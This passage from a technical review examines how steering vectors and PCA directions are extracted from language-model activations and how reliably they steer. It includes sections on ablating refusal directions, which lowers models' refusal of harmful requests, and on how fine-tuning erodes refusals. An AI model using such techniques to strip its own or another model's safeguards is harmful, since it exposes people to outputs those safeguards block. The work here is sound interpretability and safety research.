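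They then tested each vector on new prompts, which contained an instruction to show or suppress the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting tended to remain so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the slopes were smaller on average in the new settings, which a rank correlation doesn't show because it only compares the order of the datasets. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because steering is most useful where the model doesn't already behave as intended.

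The new prompts use different instructions with the same kind of question. Questions from another source would be a harder test, because the confounds could change too. The role-play scenarios of Bürger and colleagues are closer to that test. *Skin-Deep* also checks its directions on held-out prompts and at other token positions.

Steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, so Tan and colleagues concluded that it is mostly a property of the dataset. It may therefore be possible to predict steerability from the contrast data before steering.

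### Agreement among the paired differences

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for such a predictor in 36 of these datasets, again with Llama 2 7B and the mean difference. They measured directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the paired differences and their mean. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

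Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a sense of the size of these differences. On the most steerable datasets, a typical paired difference was about twice as long as the mean difference. On the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because differences pointing in conflicting directions cancelled in the average. The projections of the differences onto the mean direction average exactly |*m*|, so these ratios correspond to typical cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. (With 250 pairs of pure noise, the figure would be about 0.06.)

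For the six most steerable datasets, the average shift in the logit gap was between 2.1 and 3.2, depending on the prompt type used for extraction. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of the intended answer by roughly 8 to 23. Steering still moved the gap the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions. For the six least steerable datasets, it did so on about half the questions, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

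The vector's length probably explains some of the link between agreement and effect size. Individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, so higher agreement makes their mean longer, and adding it once changes the activations more. The share of questions that move the wrong way depends less on length. Agreement also predicts this share, which is better evidence that direction matters.

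Agreement also affects how many pairs a stable vector needs. The thesis drew subsets from 500 pairs and compared each subset's mean difference with that of all 500. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and the more steerable datasets needed fewer pairs to reach these levels. But the full set includes each subset, and this overlap alone would give 100 pairs of pure noise a cosine of 0.45. If the noise is independent between pairs, a cosine of 0.9 with the full set corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100. The thesis concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, but that may be too few if two independent samples must agree closely.

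### Different prompts, different vectors

Braun and colleagues also extracted vectors from the same datasets using seven prompt types, built from combinations of a supplied answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. The pairwise cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest values may be partly due to activations being read at different positions, at the last prompt token for prompts without a supplied answer and at the answer for the others.

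No prompt type steered clearly better than the rest, and a dataset that was easy to steer with one was usually easy to steer with the others. Vectors from different prompt types can have low cosine similarity and still steer similarly if each contains part of a shared, effective direction along with large components that have little influence on the answer. For example, two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the effective direction, and nothing else in common, have a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with each other. Low similarity between prompt types is therefore weak evidence that either vector has failed.

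The vectors aren't interchangeable, though. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, their effects on individual questions were much less similar than their average effects on each dataset, and were sometimes negatively correlated.

The same comparison shows that a reproducible vector isn't necessarily a better one. With an instruction and no supplied answer, as few as ten pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most datasets. These vectors still steered no more reliably than the slower ones. All the pairs in a dataset contain the same two instructions, so the differences probably agree partly because the wording never changes. A second sample of questions with the same instructions can't expose this, whereas rewriting the instructions could. (All the tests used the format with no instruction, which may have favoured vectors extracted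 in that format.)

### Separability and its confounders

Separability is how far apart the means of the two sets of activations are, relative to their spread. Braun and colleagues measured it along the mean difference, as the gap between the two means divided by the typical standard deviation. As with directional agreement among the pairs, higher values went with larger effects and fewer failures.

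The thesis reports a similar pattern along directions learned by two classifiers. Even for the least steerable datasets, the classifiers separated the training activations almost completely. This is expected, because a classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their simplest measure is a signal-to-noise ratio,

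|*m*|² / (trace *T* + trace *B*)

which divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes. They computed it for every combination of dataset and layer and correlated it with the steering slope. They did the same for directional agreement and two geometric measures. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the classes separable, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the paired differences fill.

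| Measure | Correlation, range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The signal-to-noise ratio might correlate with ease of steering only because some datasets, or the middle layers, are both well separated and easy to steer for an unrelated reason. To test this, Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the variation that dataset labels could predict and correlated what remained, then did the same with layer labels. The correlation persisted in both cases, although controlling for dataset lowered the rank correlation to 0.56. The variation left after that control is between layers and models, so a researcher might use the ratio to choose a layer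 as well as to decide whether a dataset is worth steering with.

Neither control accounts for the vector's length. If the researchers added the mean difference without rescaling it, a longer vector would raise both the signal-to-noise ratio and the slope, as in the earlier study. They caution that their results are correlations and that they tested only multiple-choice answers.

One experiment tested the ratio on artificial activations with a known feature direction and other features added as noise. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction, and almost no correlation with how much the features overlapped. The first result follows almost directly from the mathematics, because in the isotropic model the squared cosine between the mean difference and the true shift rises with the signal-to-noise ratio when the number of pairs is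 fixed. The experiment confirms that the ratio measures how well the data determine a direction, whether that direction is the behaviour or a consistent confound.

### What carries over to PCA

All of these predictors come from experiments with the mean difference, and they apply only partly to PCA. The ratio of the typical difference's length to the mean's is useful for uncentred difference PCA. If this ratio is two and the shift is the same in every pair, the shift holds about a quarter of the energy, so a perpendicular nuisance becomes the first component only if it accounts for more than a third of the remaining variance. If the ratio is four, about 7% is enough. Low agreement should therefore damage uncentred PCA more than it damages the mean difference, which only becomes shorter and noisier.

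High agreement among the paired differences can be bad for centred difference PCA, which discards whatever they share, so the method may fail on a dataset that looks ideal by the standards of Braun and colleagues. The signal-to-noise ratio does not take the pairing into account. Well-matched pairs can vary greatly in topic and still have almost the same difference, and the ratio would then understate how well the mean difference or uncentred PCA could do.

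### Two meanings of a stable subspace

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made resampling part of the extraction in Neural FOXP2, a method that aims to make Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They express each layer's activations in a learned dictionary of sparse features and subtract the feature values for an English prompt from those for its translation. They then run uncentred PCA on these differences, using selected features rather than the raw residual stream.

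They keep components only up to the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values, or fewer if the spectrum is already concentrated. Cutting at a gap helps keep the subspace stable. They then bootstrap the sets of translations, refit the subspace each time, and take the median of trace(*PP′*)/*k* over pairs of refits.

Saha and colleagues used the score to help choose which layers to edit, so the chosen layers will look more stable than they would on new data. Their results table lists a "bootstrap stability" of 0.91 for the full method and 0.41 for edits in other layers. It also lists 0.18 for asking the model to answer in the other language, which involves no subspace, so the column must measure something other than the subspace score, or something in addition to it.

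Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, call their PCA tool, FlowLens, stable in another sense. FlowLens runs centred PCA, without contrasts, on residual vectors pooled from many prompts and all layers. The researchers ran it on 450 prompts with and without a question mark, and positions along the first component had a correlation above 0.98 between the two versions at every layer. This shows that the component is insensitive to punctuation, but they did not test whether a new set of prompts would give the same component. They support the stability claim with Weyl's theorem, which bounds changes in eigenvalues. Principal components are eigenvectors, so bounding their changes also requires an eigengap.

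Liu and colleagues' comparison between models shows the risk of matching components by number. They trained one model only on safety data and others on general data, then compared each model's third component with that of a common reference. The cosine was 0.84 for the safety model and above 0.98 for the general ones. They interpret the lower figure as a disruption of the model's internal structure, but it could also come from a rotation among components with similar eigenvalues. The principal angles between the safety model's three-dimensional subspace and the reference's would help to distinguish the two explanations.

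### Moving to another layer

Directions from two layers of the same model can be compared directly because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Their cosine similarity may be low even when the method works, since an early layer may represent the words of a false claim and a later one the decision to go along with it. It is more useful to check whether the result depends on one lucky choice of layer. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on validation data and found that the best layer was much the same for most of their datasets.

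The average length of residual stream vectors changes with depth. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 9 at the start of a small Llama model and 942 at the end, so adding a vector of fixed length is a far weaker intervention in a late layer. These differences also affect PCA on several layers pooled together, because variance grows with the square of length. If the relative spread stayed the same, the last layer would have about 10,000 times the variance of the first, and the components would describe almost nothing but the last few layers. Scaling each layer to the same average length prevents this, but it also hides any real change in strength.

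### A few very large coordinates

Single coordinates can dominate in the same way. Trained models have some residual stream entries with values far larger than the rest, although Barez and colleagues are right that nothing in the stream's arithmetic singles out individual entries. Saha and colleagues cite two earlier works on these outliers. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) studied outlier features because they matter for running models at reduced numerical precision. Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024) connected rare "super activations" to a tiny number of weights whose removal can ruin the model. Such extreme values are also commonly called massive activations.

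A large value does not affect difference PCA if it is constant, because subtraction cancels it, but it can dominate the result if it varies. Suppose one coordinate of the paired differences has a standard deviation of 50 and each of the other 4,095 has a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate then accounts for 38% of the variance and becomes the first component. This will probably happen in every resample and on every set of prompts, so the component would pass a stability test perfectly even though it gives no information about sycophancy.

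Rare outliers have the opposite effect. If the coordinate jumps by 300 in one of 200 pairs, that pair adds an energy of 450 along that coordinate, far more than the leading eigenvalue of 33.5 in the isotropic example. Leaving out the pair changes the first component completely. The mean difference is less sensitive, because the jump adds only 1.5 to it, which turns the direction of a shift of squared length 10 by about 25 degrees.

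One remedy is to scale every paired difference to length one before PCA, much as Punglia and colleagues scaled their activations. This limits the influence of any single pair, so it helps with rare outliers. It doesn't help when the same coordinate dominates most of the differences, since scaling leaves their directions unchanged. It also gives a pair in which the behaviour barely changed as much weight as one in which it changed a lot.

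Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σⱼ deals with a persistently large coordinate, but it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. The researcher must also convert the result back correctly. If the direction in the scaled coordinates has entries *w*ⱼ, the weights for monitoring raw activations are *w*ⱼ/σⱼ, but the vector to add when steering has entries *w*ⱼσⱼ. Confusing the two may give a direction very far from the intended one.

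Whitening goes further and rescales along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix so that every direction has variance 1. If the researcher whitens the paired differences with their own covariance, centred PCA cannot rank directions, because all the eigenvalues are equal. Whitening with a separate background set avoids this, but it in effect divides target variance by background variance, so it needs many background runs or regularisation. For a mean difference, whitening with the within-class covariance gives the direction of the best linear classifier under Gaussian noise. In the earlier cigar-shaped example, this direction was better for monitoring and worse for steering.

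Saha and colleagues recommend avoiding outlier coordinates when editing a model, or holding them fixed. A researcher can apply the same idea to extraction by fitting the subspace with and without the few largest coordinates and measuring the principal angles between the two fits. Small angles mean the outliers had little influence. If the angles are large, the researcher still has to find out whether those coordinates carried part of the behaviour, because leaving them out would then remove that part.

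## Intervention tests: whether the direction drives the behaviour

A direction can separate intact from compromised runs in every new sample without influencing the behaviour. It may track a confound or reflect something the model has already done. For example, the activations at the full stop after "Yes, you're right" almost certainly reflect that the assistant has given in, but changing them there can't alter the sentence it has already written. The model may also represent a property along a direction that no later step uses to produce the behaviour. To test whether a direction influences the behaviour, researchers change the activation along it while the model runs and observe whether the behaviour changes.

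### What to compare an intervention with

Almost any edit to the residual stream might change the output, so researchers usually repeat the edit with a random direction as a control. This comparison is fair for steering, where they can give both vectors the same length, but much weaker for ablation. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts for on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation, while the leading component may account for hundreds of times as much. If ablating the leading component has a large effect and ablating a random direction has none, the reason could be that the first edit was bigger.

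A later component from the same data, such as the fourth, is a better control because the activations vary along it. Ideally, ablating it would also remove about as much of the activation as ablating the direction under test.

The edited model's text must also stay coherent. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified variant of their method that lowered sycophancy by up to 35.8 percentage points on average, more than twice as much as the full method. But at the strongest setting, a Llama model's honesty rate also fell almost to zero on two of the three datasets, because nearly all its replies were neither honest nor sycophantic. Counting only sycophantic replies would have made the variant look successful even though it had damaged the model's answers.

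When an intervention has no effect, the researcher needs a positive control to check that the same code can change a behaviour known to respond. Even if the control works, a null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the strength or layer may be wrong, or the model may also represent the same information along other directions.

### cPCA on aligned and base checkpoints

*Skin-Deep* applies cPCA to refusal, using a safety-trained checkpoint as the target and its base model as the background. Both models receive the same 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions, matched for token length, and the researchers record the residual stream at the last token.

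cPCA is blind to a uniform shift between its two datasets, but here each dataset contains both kinds of prompt. With equal numbers of each, a gap *m* between the harmful and benign means adds *mm*ᵀ/4 to the covariance matrix. If training widened the gap, its direction has more variance in the target than in the background, so cPCA can find it. Only a shift that training applied to all the prompts alike is invisible.

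The researchers set the contrast weight α to 100. They had tried eight values from 1 to 1,000 and kept the one that let a classifier best distinguish harmful from benign prompts in a held-out fifth of the data. The extraction therefore depends on the labels, although cPCA itself doesn't use them. At this weight, a direction scores above zero only if the variance along it is more than 100 times larger in the aligned model than in the base model, which favours directions along which the base model's activations hardly vary.

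They then fitted the first cPCA component on half of the prompts and measured how well it separated harmful from benign prompts in the other half. In the four core models, the two groups' means were 2.71 to 3.23 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means would classify 91% to 95% of prompts correctly.

This separation may partly reflect where the prompts came from. The harmful requests come from three collections of safety tests, and the benign instructions from two collections of everyday requests to assistants. These collections probably differ in vocabulary, phrasing and subject matter as well as harmfulness, and matching prompt length removes only one confound. Testing on held-out prompts from the same collections can't reveal the others. Harmless requests worded like the harmful ones would be a stronger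 test.

Comparing token positions doesn't show whether the direction tracks harm or writing style either. In five models with chat formatting, the separation was 2.78 to 7.35 standard deviations at the last token but only 0.20 to 0.26 at the first. *Skin-Deep* considers this consistent with information accumulating across the prompt. But a transformer's activation at the first token cannot depend on later tokens, and with chat formatting the first token is usually part of a template that every prompt shares. The separation there would be close to zero whichever of the two the direction tracked.

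The researchers also compared the subspace of the first five cPCA components with the mean difference between harmful and benign prompts, which Arditi and colleagues had previously linked to refusal. The mean difference lay within 20 degrees of the subspace in five of eight models, and at 29, 41 and 77 degrees in the other three. A random direction would lie at about 88 degrees. The first component alone was much less similar to the mean difference, with an average cosine across layers of between 0.10 and 0.33 in the core models. cPCA therefore often captures the mean difference, but spreads it over several components.

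To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers ablated them one at a time, at a single layer, while six models responded to 100 harmful requests. The refusal rates follow, with an asterisk marking a detectable fall, where the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below that of the unedited model.

| Model | Unedited | Ordinary PCA | cPCA | Mean difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
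| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 2%* | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | 68%* | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | 8%* | 9%* | 13%* | 28% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | 6%* | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

At least one direction detectably lowered refusal in four of the six models. The mean difference lowered it in three, the first ordinary principal component in two, and the first cPCA component only in Mistral-7B-v0.2, where the other two also lowered it. The contrast with the base model therefore didn't reveal any influential direction that simpler methods had missed. However, the criterion is strict, and if the same 100 requests were used throughout, a paired test would be more sensitive and might have detected the fall in SOLAR's refusal rate from 22% to 11%.

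The experiment provides little evidence about what drives refusal in a model that refuses reliably, because only Qwen and Gemma usually refused before any edit. Of the six edits to these two models, only one had a detectable effect, and Qwen still refused 68% of the time after it. Four other models refused fewer than a third of the requests at baseline, and Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused only four requests, which left little refusal for an edit to remove.

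In the non-leading control, which the researchers ran only on Llama, ablating the fourth principal component increased refusal from 14% to 32%. This change was larger than the one from ablating the first component, and in the opposite direction. Removing a random direction had no effect. Llama's refusal rate may therefore be sensitive to the removal of many high-variance directions, in which case the first component's effect is less distinctive than the random control suggests. The paper also gives no measure of how fluent the edited replies were.

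Finally, the researchers combined their measurements into a fragility score, intended to predict how easily further training would weaken a model's refusals. For each layer ℓ out of *L*, they take the separation *d* along the first cPCA component and its cosine *c* with the mean difference, and add up

(ℓ/*L*) · |*d*| · (1 − |*c*|)

over all layers. They then trained seven models further on small sets of harmless instructions, which is known to erode refusals. Five of the seven had complied with at most 10% of harmful requests beforehand. Among these, Gemma had the lowest score, and it was the only one that didn't comply with every harmful request after training on the largest set. If the score were unrelated to fragility, the lowest score would still belong to the exceptional model one time in five. Gemma also reached full compliance with some of the smaller training sets, so the score's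 predictive value is unproven.

### Side effects on neighbouring behaviours

An ablation that changes the intended behaviour may change other behaviours just as much. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured this for five categories of request that models tend to refuse, including copyright violations, sexual content and deception. For each request they built a contrast pair from two instructions, one telling the model to comply and the other telling it to follow safety policies strictly. They then ran centred difference PCA on each category and kept two components.

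They then ablated one category's subspace and tested requests from all five. Instead of generating replies, they measured the log-probability of the word "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". A change of 4 on this scale multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55. The average sizes of the changes, over the last 12 layers, were as follows:

| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random subspace |
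|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The side effects were 91% to 96% as large as the intended effect. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that the extracted subspaces had 147 to 319 times the effect of random ones. The comparison between categories is more informative because both edits remove subspaces extracted in the same way, whereas two random directions contain only about 0.05% of an activation's squared length.

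The number of components also matters. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the results by rank were:

| Rank | Same category | Other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

The third component added nothing to the intended effect and made the side effects a third larger. Sharma and colleagues chose rank 2 as a compromise between strength and selectivity. Rank 1 would be better for changing one category and leaving the rest alone, though the effect might be weaker. Higher ranks worked better for He and colleagues, but they were correcting one behaviour and didn't need to separate it from four closely related ones.

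The overlap between two categories' subspaces only loosely predicts the size of the side effects between them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues first removed what they call the decision subspace, the two components whose scores correlate most strongly with the choice between refusing and complying. They then measured the remaining overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles. Its correlation with the size of the side effects was 0.43 for Llama, 0.21 for Mistral and 0.16 for Gemma.

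Overlap also can't explain why side effects are often one-sided, because the overlap between two subspaces is the same in both directions. In Gemma, ablating the deception subspace strongly affected responses to requests for harmful and sexual content, but ablating the subspaces for those requests had little effect on deception. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a subspace has wider effects if it lies close to the decision subspace, which fits their results better in Llama and Gemma than in Mistral.

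The design may make behaviours look more entangled than they generally are, because the five categories are varieties of one behaviour, all the contrast pairs use the same two instructions, and the outcome is always the same pair of words. It is also unclear how specific the subspaces are to their categories. Refitting the subspaces on resampled data gave average overlaps of 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral. If these figures compare refits for the same category, then in two of the models they are almost the same as the overlaps between different categories, which were 0.67 in Llama and 0.33 in Mistral. A sycophancy dataset gave broadly similar patterns.

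### Detection without control

In its hallucination study, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a direction that perfectly detected the questions that trigger hallucination but steered the model the wrong way. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The model often made up answers to the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier separated the two kinds of question without error, and the mean difference also separated them perfectly. When the researchers added the mean difference during generation, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

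The model's output weights, which contain a vector for every token in the vocabulary, provided a direction that does produce refusals. Adding a token's vector to the final residual stream makes that token more likely. The refusal direction was the average vector for openings such as "No" and "cannot" minus the average for openings such as "The" and "Yes". Its cosine with the mean difference was −0.06, so the two were almost perpendicular.

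They also built a detection direction from the output weights by contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They interpret this small, consistent value as a sign of the gap between detecting and acting. However, the word lists for the two directions share some tokens. "I" is on the favoured side of both lists, "The" is on the opposed side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the shared tokens alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The consistency across models may therefore come largely from reusing the same lists.

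The same study includes a behaviour that is easy to control. Gemma normally puts code-fence markers around JSON. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the fence marker from the one for an opening brace and added the result to the residual stream. The markers disappeared from every reply, and the JSON remained valid. None of the 100 random directions of the same length, or the ten directions built from irrelevant token pairs, had this effect. The brace-minus-fence direction also detected whether the markers would appear. But a direction built from the activations with and without markers was nearly perpendicular to it, as in the hallucination case.

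The researchers report that the cosine between a detection direction and a known steering direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When the cosine is low, the behaviour may be easy or hard to control. Many different directions can detect the same property in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the cosine depends on which one the researcher uses.

They tried to narrow the gap between detection and refusal by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, steering with the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. This is a useful improvement, but the comparison is with no steering. In an earlier trial with 20 invented items, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the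 rotated one 90%, a difference of one item, so the rotation may contribute little to the benefit.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for a similar gap in medical reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B answered each examination question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. These errors seem like good candidates for steering because the model can reach the right answer.

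A classifier found a real but weak signal separating overthinking from other kinds of error. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 62.3%, and it identified only 34% of the overthinking errors. Separating overthinking from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tested 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions. The configurations included mean differences, classifier weights and subspaces of up to five dimensions, at various layers and strengths. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with the vector for the detected type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Adding the direction common to all the correct-minus-incorrect contrasts lowered it by 12.1 points.

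The implementation is unlikely to be broken, because steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined in detail, and the same code successfully steered refusal. The 29 null results are slightly weaker evidence than Liu suggests. A single test had only about a 20% chance of detecting an improvement of 2.5 points. Liu argues that 29 null results would be almost impossible if the true effect were that large, but this assumes the tests are independent, and the configurations share test questions and use related vectors. The confidence interval still makes a large benefit from that method unlikely.

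Ablating the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ablating ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu concludes that the model needs either this direction or something that overlaps with it to reason correctly. Ablating the random directions again removed much less of the activation, so the drop in accuracy could also come from the size of the edit.

Steering may also have failed because Liu extracted most of the vectors from the last token of the finished answer. At the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason, the classifier was only 54.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the signal therefore arises while the model is answering, and may be a consequence of the error. Steering with vectors from the end of the prompt didn't help either. Such a signal can still be useful for monitoring. Withholding the 40% of answers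 that a probe rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

Correcting answers by changing the activations may be possible. Liu trained a small neural network to move overthinking activations towards correct ones, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It fixed 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Unlike a fixed vector, the network can change each activation differently.

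### Scaling a sycophancy subspace

Chen and colleagues used components from centred difference PCA to both increase and reduce sycophancy. They built 200 contrast pairs from multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion, and rearranged the options so that both members of a pair end with "Answer: (A)". In the sycophantic member, option A is the wrong answer that the user favours. In the honest member, it is the answer the model gives when the user expresses no opinion. This keeps the answer letter, a confound in many earlier datasets, out of the paired differences.

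They kept 100 components for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 150 for Gemma 2 9B. Instead of adding a vector, they rescale each activation *h* by a number β, more strongly inside the subspace than outside it. If *Q* is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, the new activation is

μ + β²*Q*(*h* − μ) + β(*I* − *Q*)(*h* − μ)

With β at 1, nothing changes. Values below 1 made the models more sycophantic, and values above 1 made them more honest. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the largest changes were as follows, in percentage points:

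| Method | More honest | Less honest | Less sycophantic | More sycophantic | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA scaling | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Few-shot examples | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |

The last column measures how consistently behaviour follows the steering strength. PCA scaling has a larger advantage over the mean difference on this measure than on the size of the changes. The pattern also held for free-form replies, where the rank correlation averaged 0.94, although each of the six tests used only 30 examples.

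These results show that the intervention works better than Liu's, but it's less clear that the principal components are responsible. Chen and colleagues define μ as the ordinary mean-difference vector, the average of the paired differences (sycophantic minus honest). Multiplying out the formula gives μ a coefficient of 1 − β outside the subspace and 1 − β² inside it. With β at 1.5, the intervention subtracts half of μ outside the subspace and 1.25 times μ inside it. With β below 1, it adds some of μ instead.

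As written, Chen and colleagues' formula both rescales activations and pushes them towards one pole, although they say it only rescales them. The push has the right sign to explain their results. Scaling alone doesn't obviously explain why larger values would favour honesty, because it amplifies both ends of every component equally. The push may not account for the whole effect, however, because the mean difference on its own gave erratic results. Testing the same μ with a random 100-dimensional subspace would help to show what the PCA components contribute.

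The method is also sensitive to its settings. Changing the exponent on β from 2 to 1.5 lowered the rank correlation from 0.92 to 0.32, and changing it to 2.5 lowered it to 0.14. Using a different number of components lowered it to 0.09. Chen and colleagues measured the share of each activation's squared length that lies inside the subspace. They chose the layer and the rank by how well this share separated sycophantic from honest examples in the 200 pairs. Some of the reported shares are puzzling. At the layer chosen for Llama, the average for sycophantic examples falls from 57% with 100 components to 51% with 200, although a larger subspace from the same fit can't contain less.

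The 200 pairs can yield at most 199 dimensions, so a 100-dimensional subspace probably contains a great deal besides sycophancy. The researchers found that the first ten components promote words of agreement and reasoning, but also unrelated programming terms. The experiment is stronger evidence that editing activations this way can control sycophancy than that PCA has isolated it.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

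An intervention can even change the behaviour exactly as intended without revealing how the model normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. If *x* is the activation from the source run and *y* is the one being edited, patching along a direction *v* of length one gives

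*y* + (*v*·*x* − *v*·*y*)*v*

so the edited activation has the source's value along *v* and keeps its own values in every perpendicular direction.

Suppose an activation has two entries. Entry 1 is 1 when the user's claim is true and −1 when it is false, but nothing later in the model uses it. Entry 2 would change the reply if it were nonzero, but it is zero in every normal run. Now suppose we patch from a run with a true claim, whose activation is (1, 0), into a run with a false claim, whose activation is (−1, 0). Patching along entry 1 doesn't change the reply because nothing later uses that entry, and patching along entry 2 doesn't change it either because both runs have zero there.

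By the formula, patching along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, gives (0, 1), so entry 2 becomes active and the reply changes. The diagonal direction tracks the truth of the claim through entry 1 and changes the reply through entry 2. These entries are unrelated, but combining them makes the direction seem to both carry the truth and control the reply. Makelov and colleagues call entry 1 a disconnected direction and entry 2 a dormant one. In this example, copying the whole activation exposes the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the reply unchanged. This part of the model therefore wasn't carrying the truth of the claim to the output.

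The inner activations of multilayer perceptrons are particularly vulnerable because they usually have several times as many entries as the residual stream they write to, so most of their dimensions can be disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a convincing but illusory direction in one of these layers, in a task where the model must identify which of two named people a sentence refers to. The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found it with a training procedure that searches for directions that change the output when patched, and such a search will find combinations of this kind if they exist.

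One objection is that the diagonal might be a genuine representation whose effect is normally cancelled. In the example, patching along the opposite diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), so the two diagonals change entry 2 in opposite directions and their effects cancel when both change. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but consider it implausible as an account of how models work, because their results suggest that nearly every multilayer perceptron between two communicating parts of a model would then contain such a cancelling pair. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a representation.

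They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and they found a direction there that passed further tests of its role in the name task. This is reassuring, since most of the methods discussed here use the residual stream. PCA should also be safer than searching for the direction with the largest effect, because a dormant direction doesn't vary in the data and so gets weight only through sampling noise. Ablation can still produce the illusion, however, because removing the diagonal from the activation (−1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which activates the dormant second entry.
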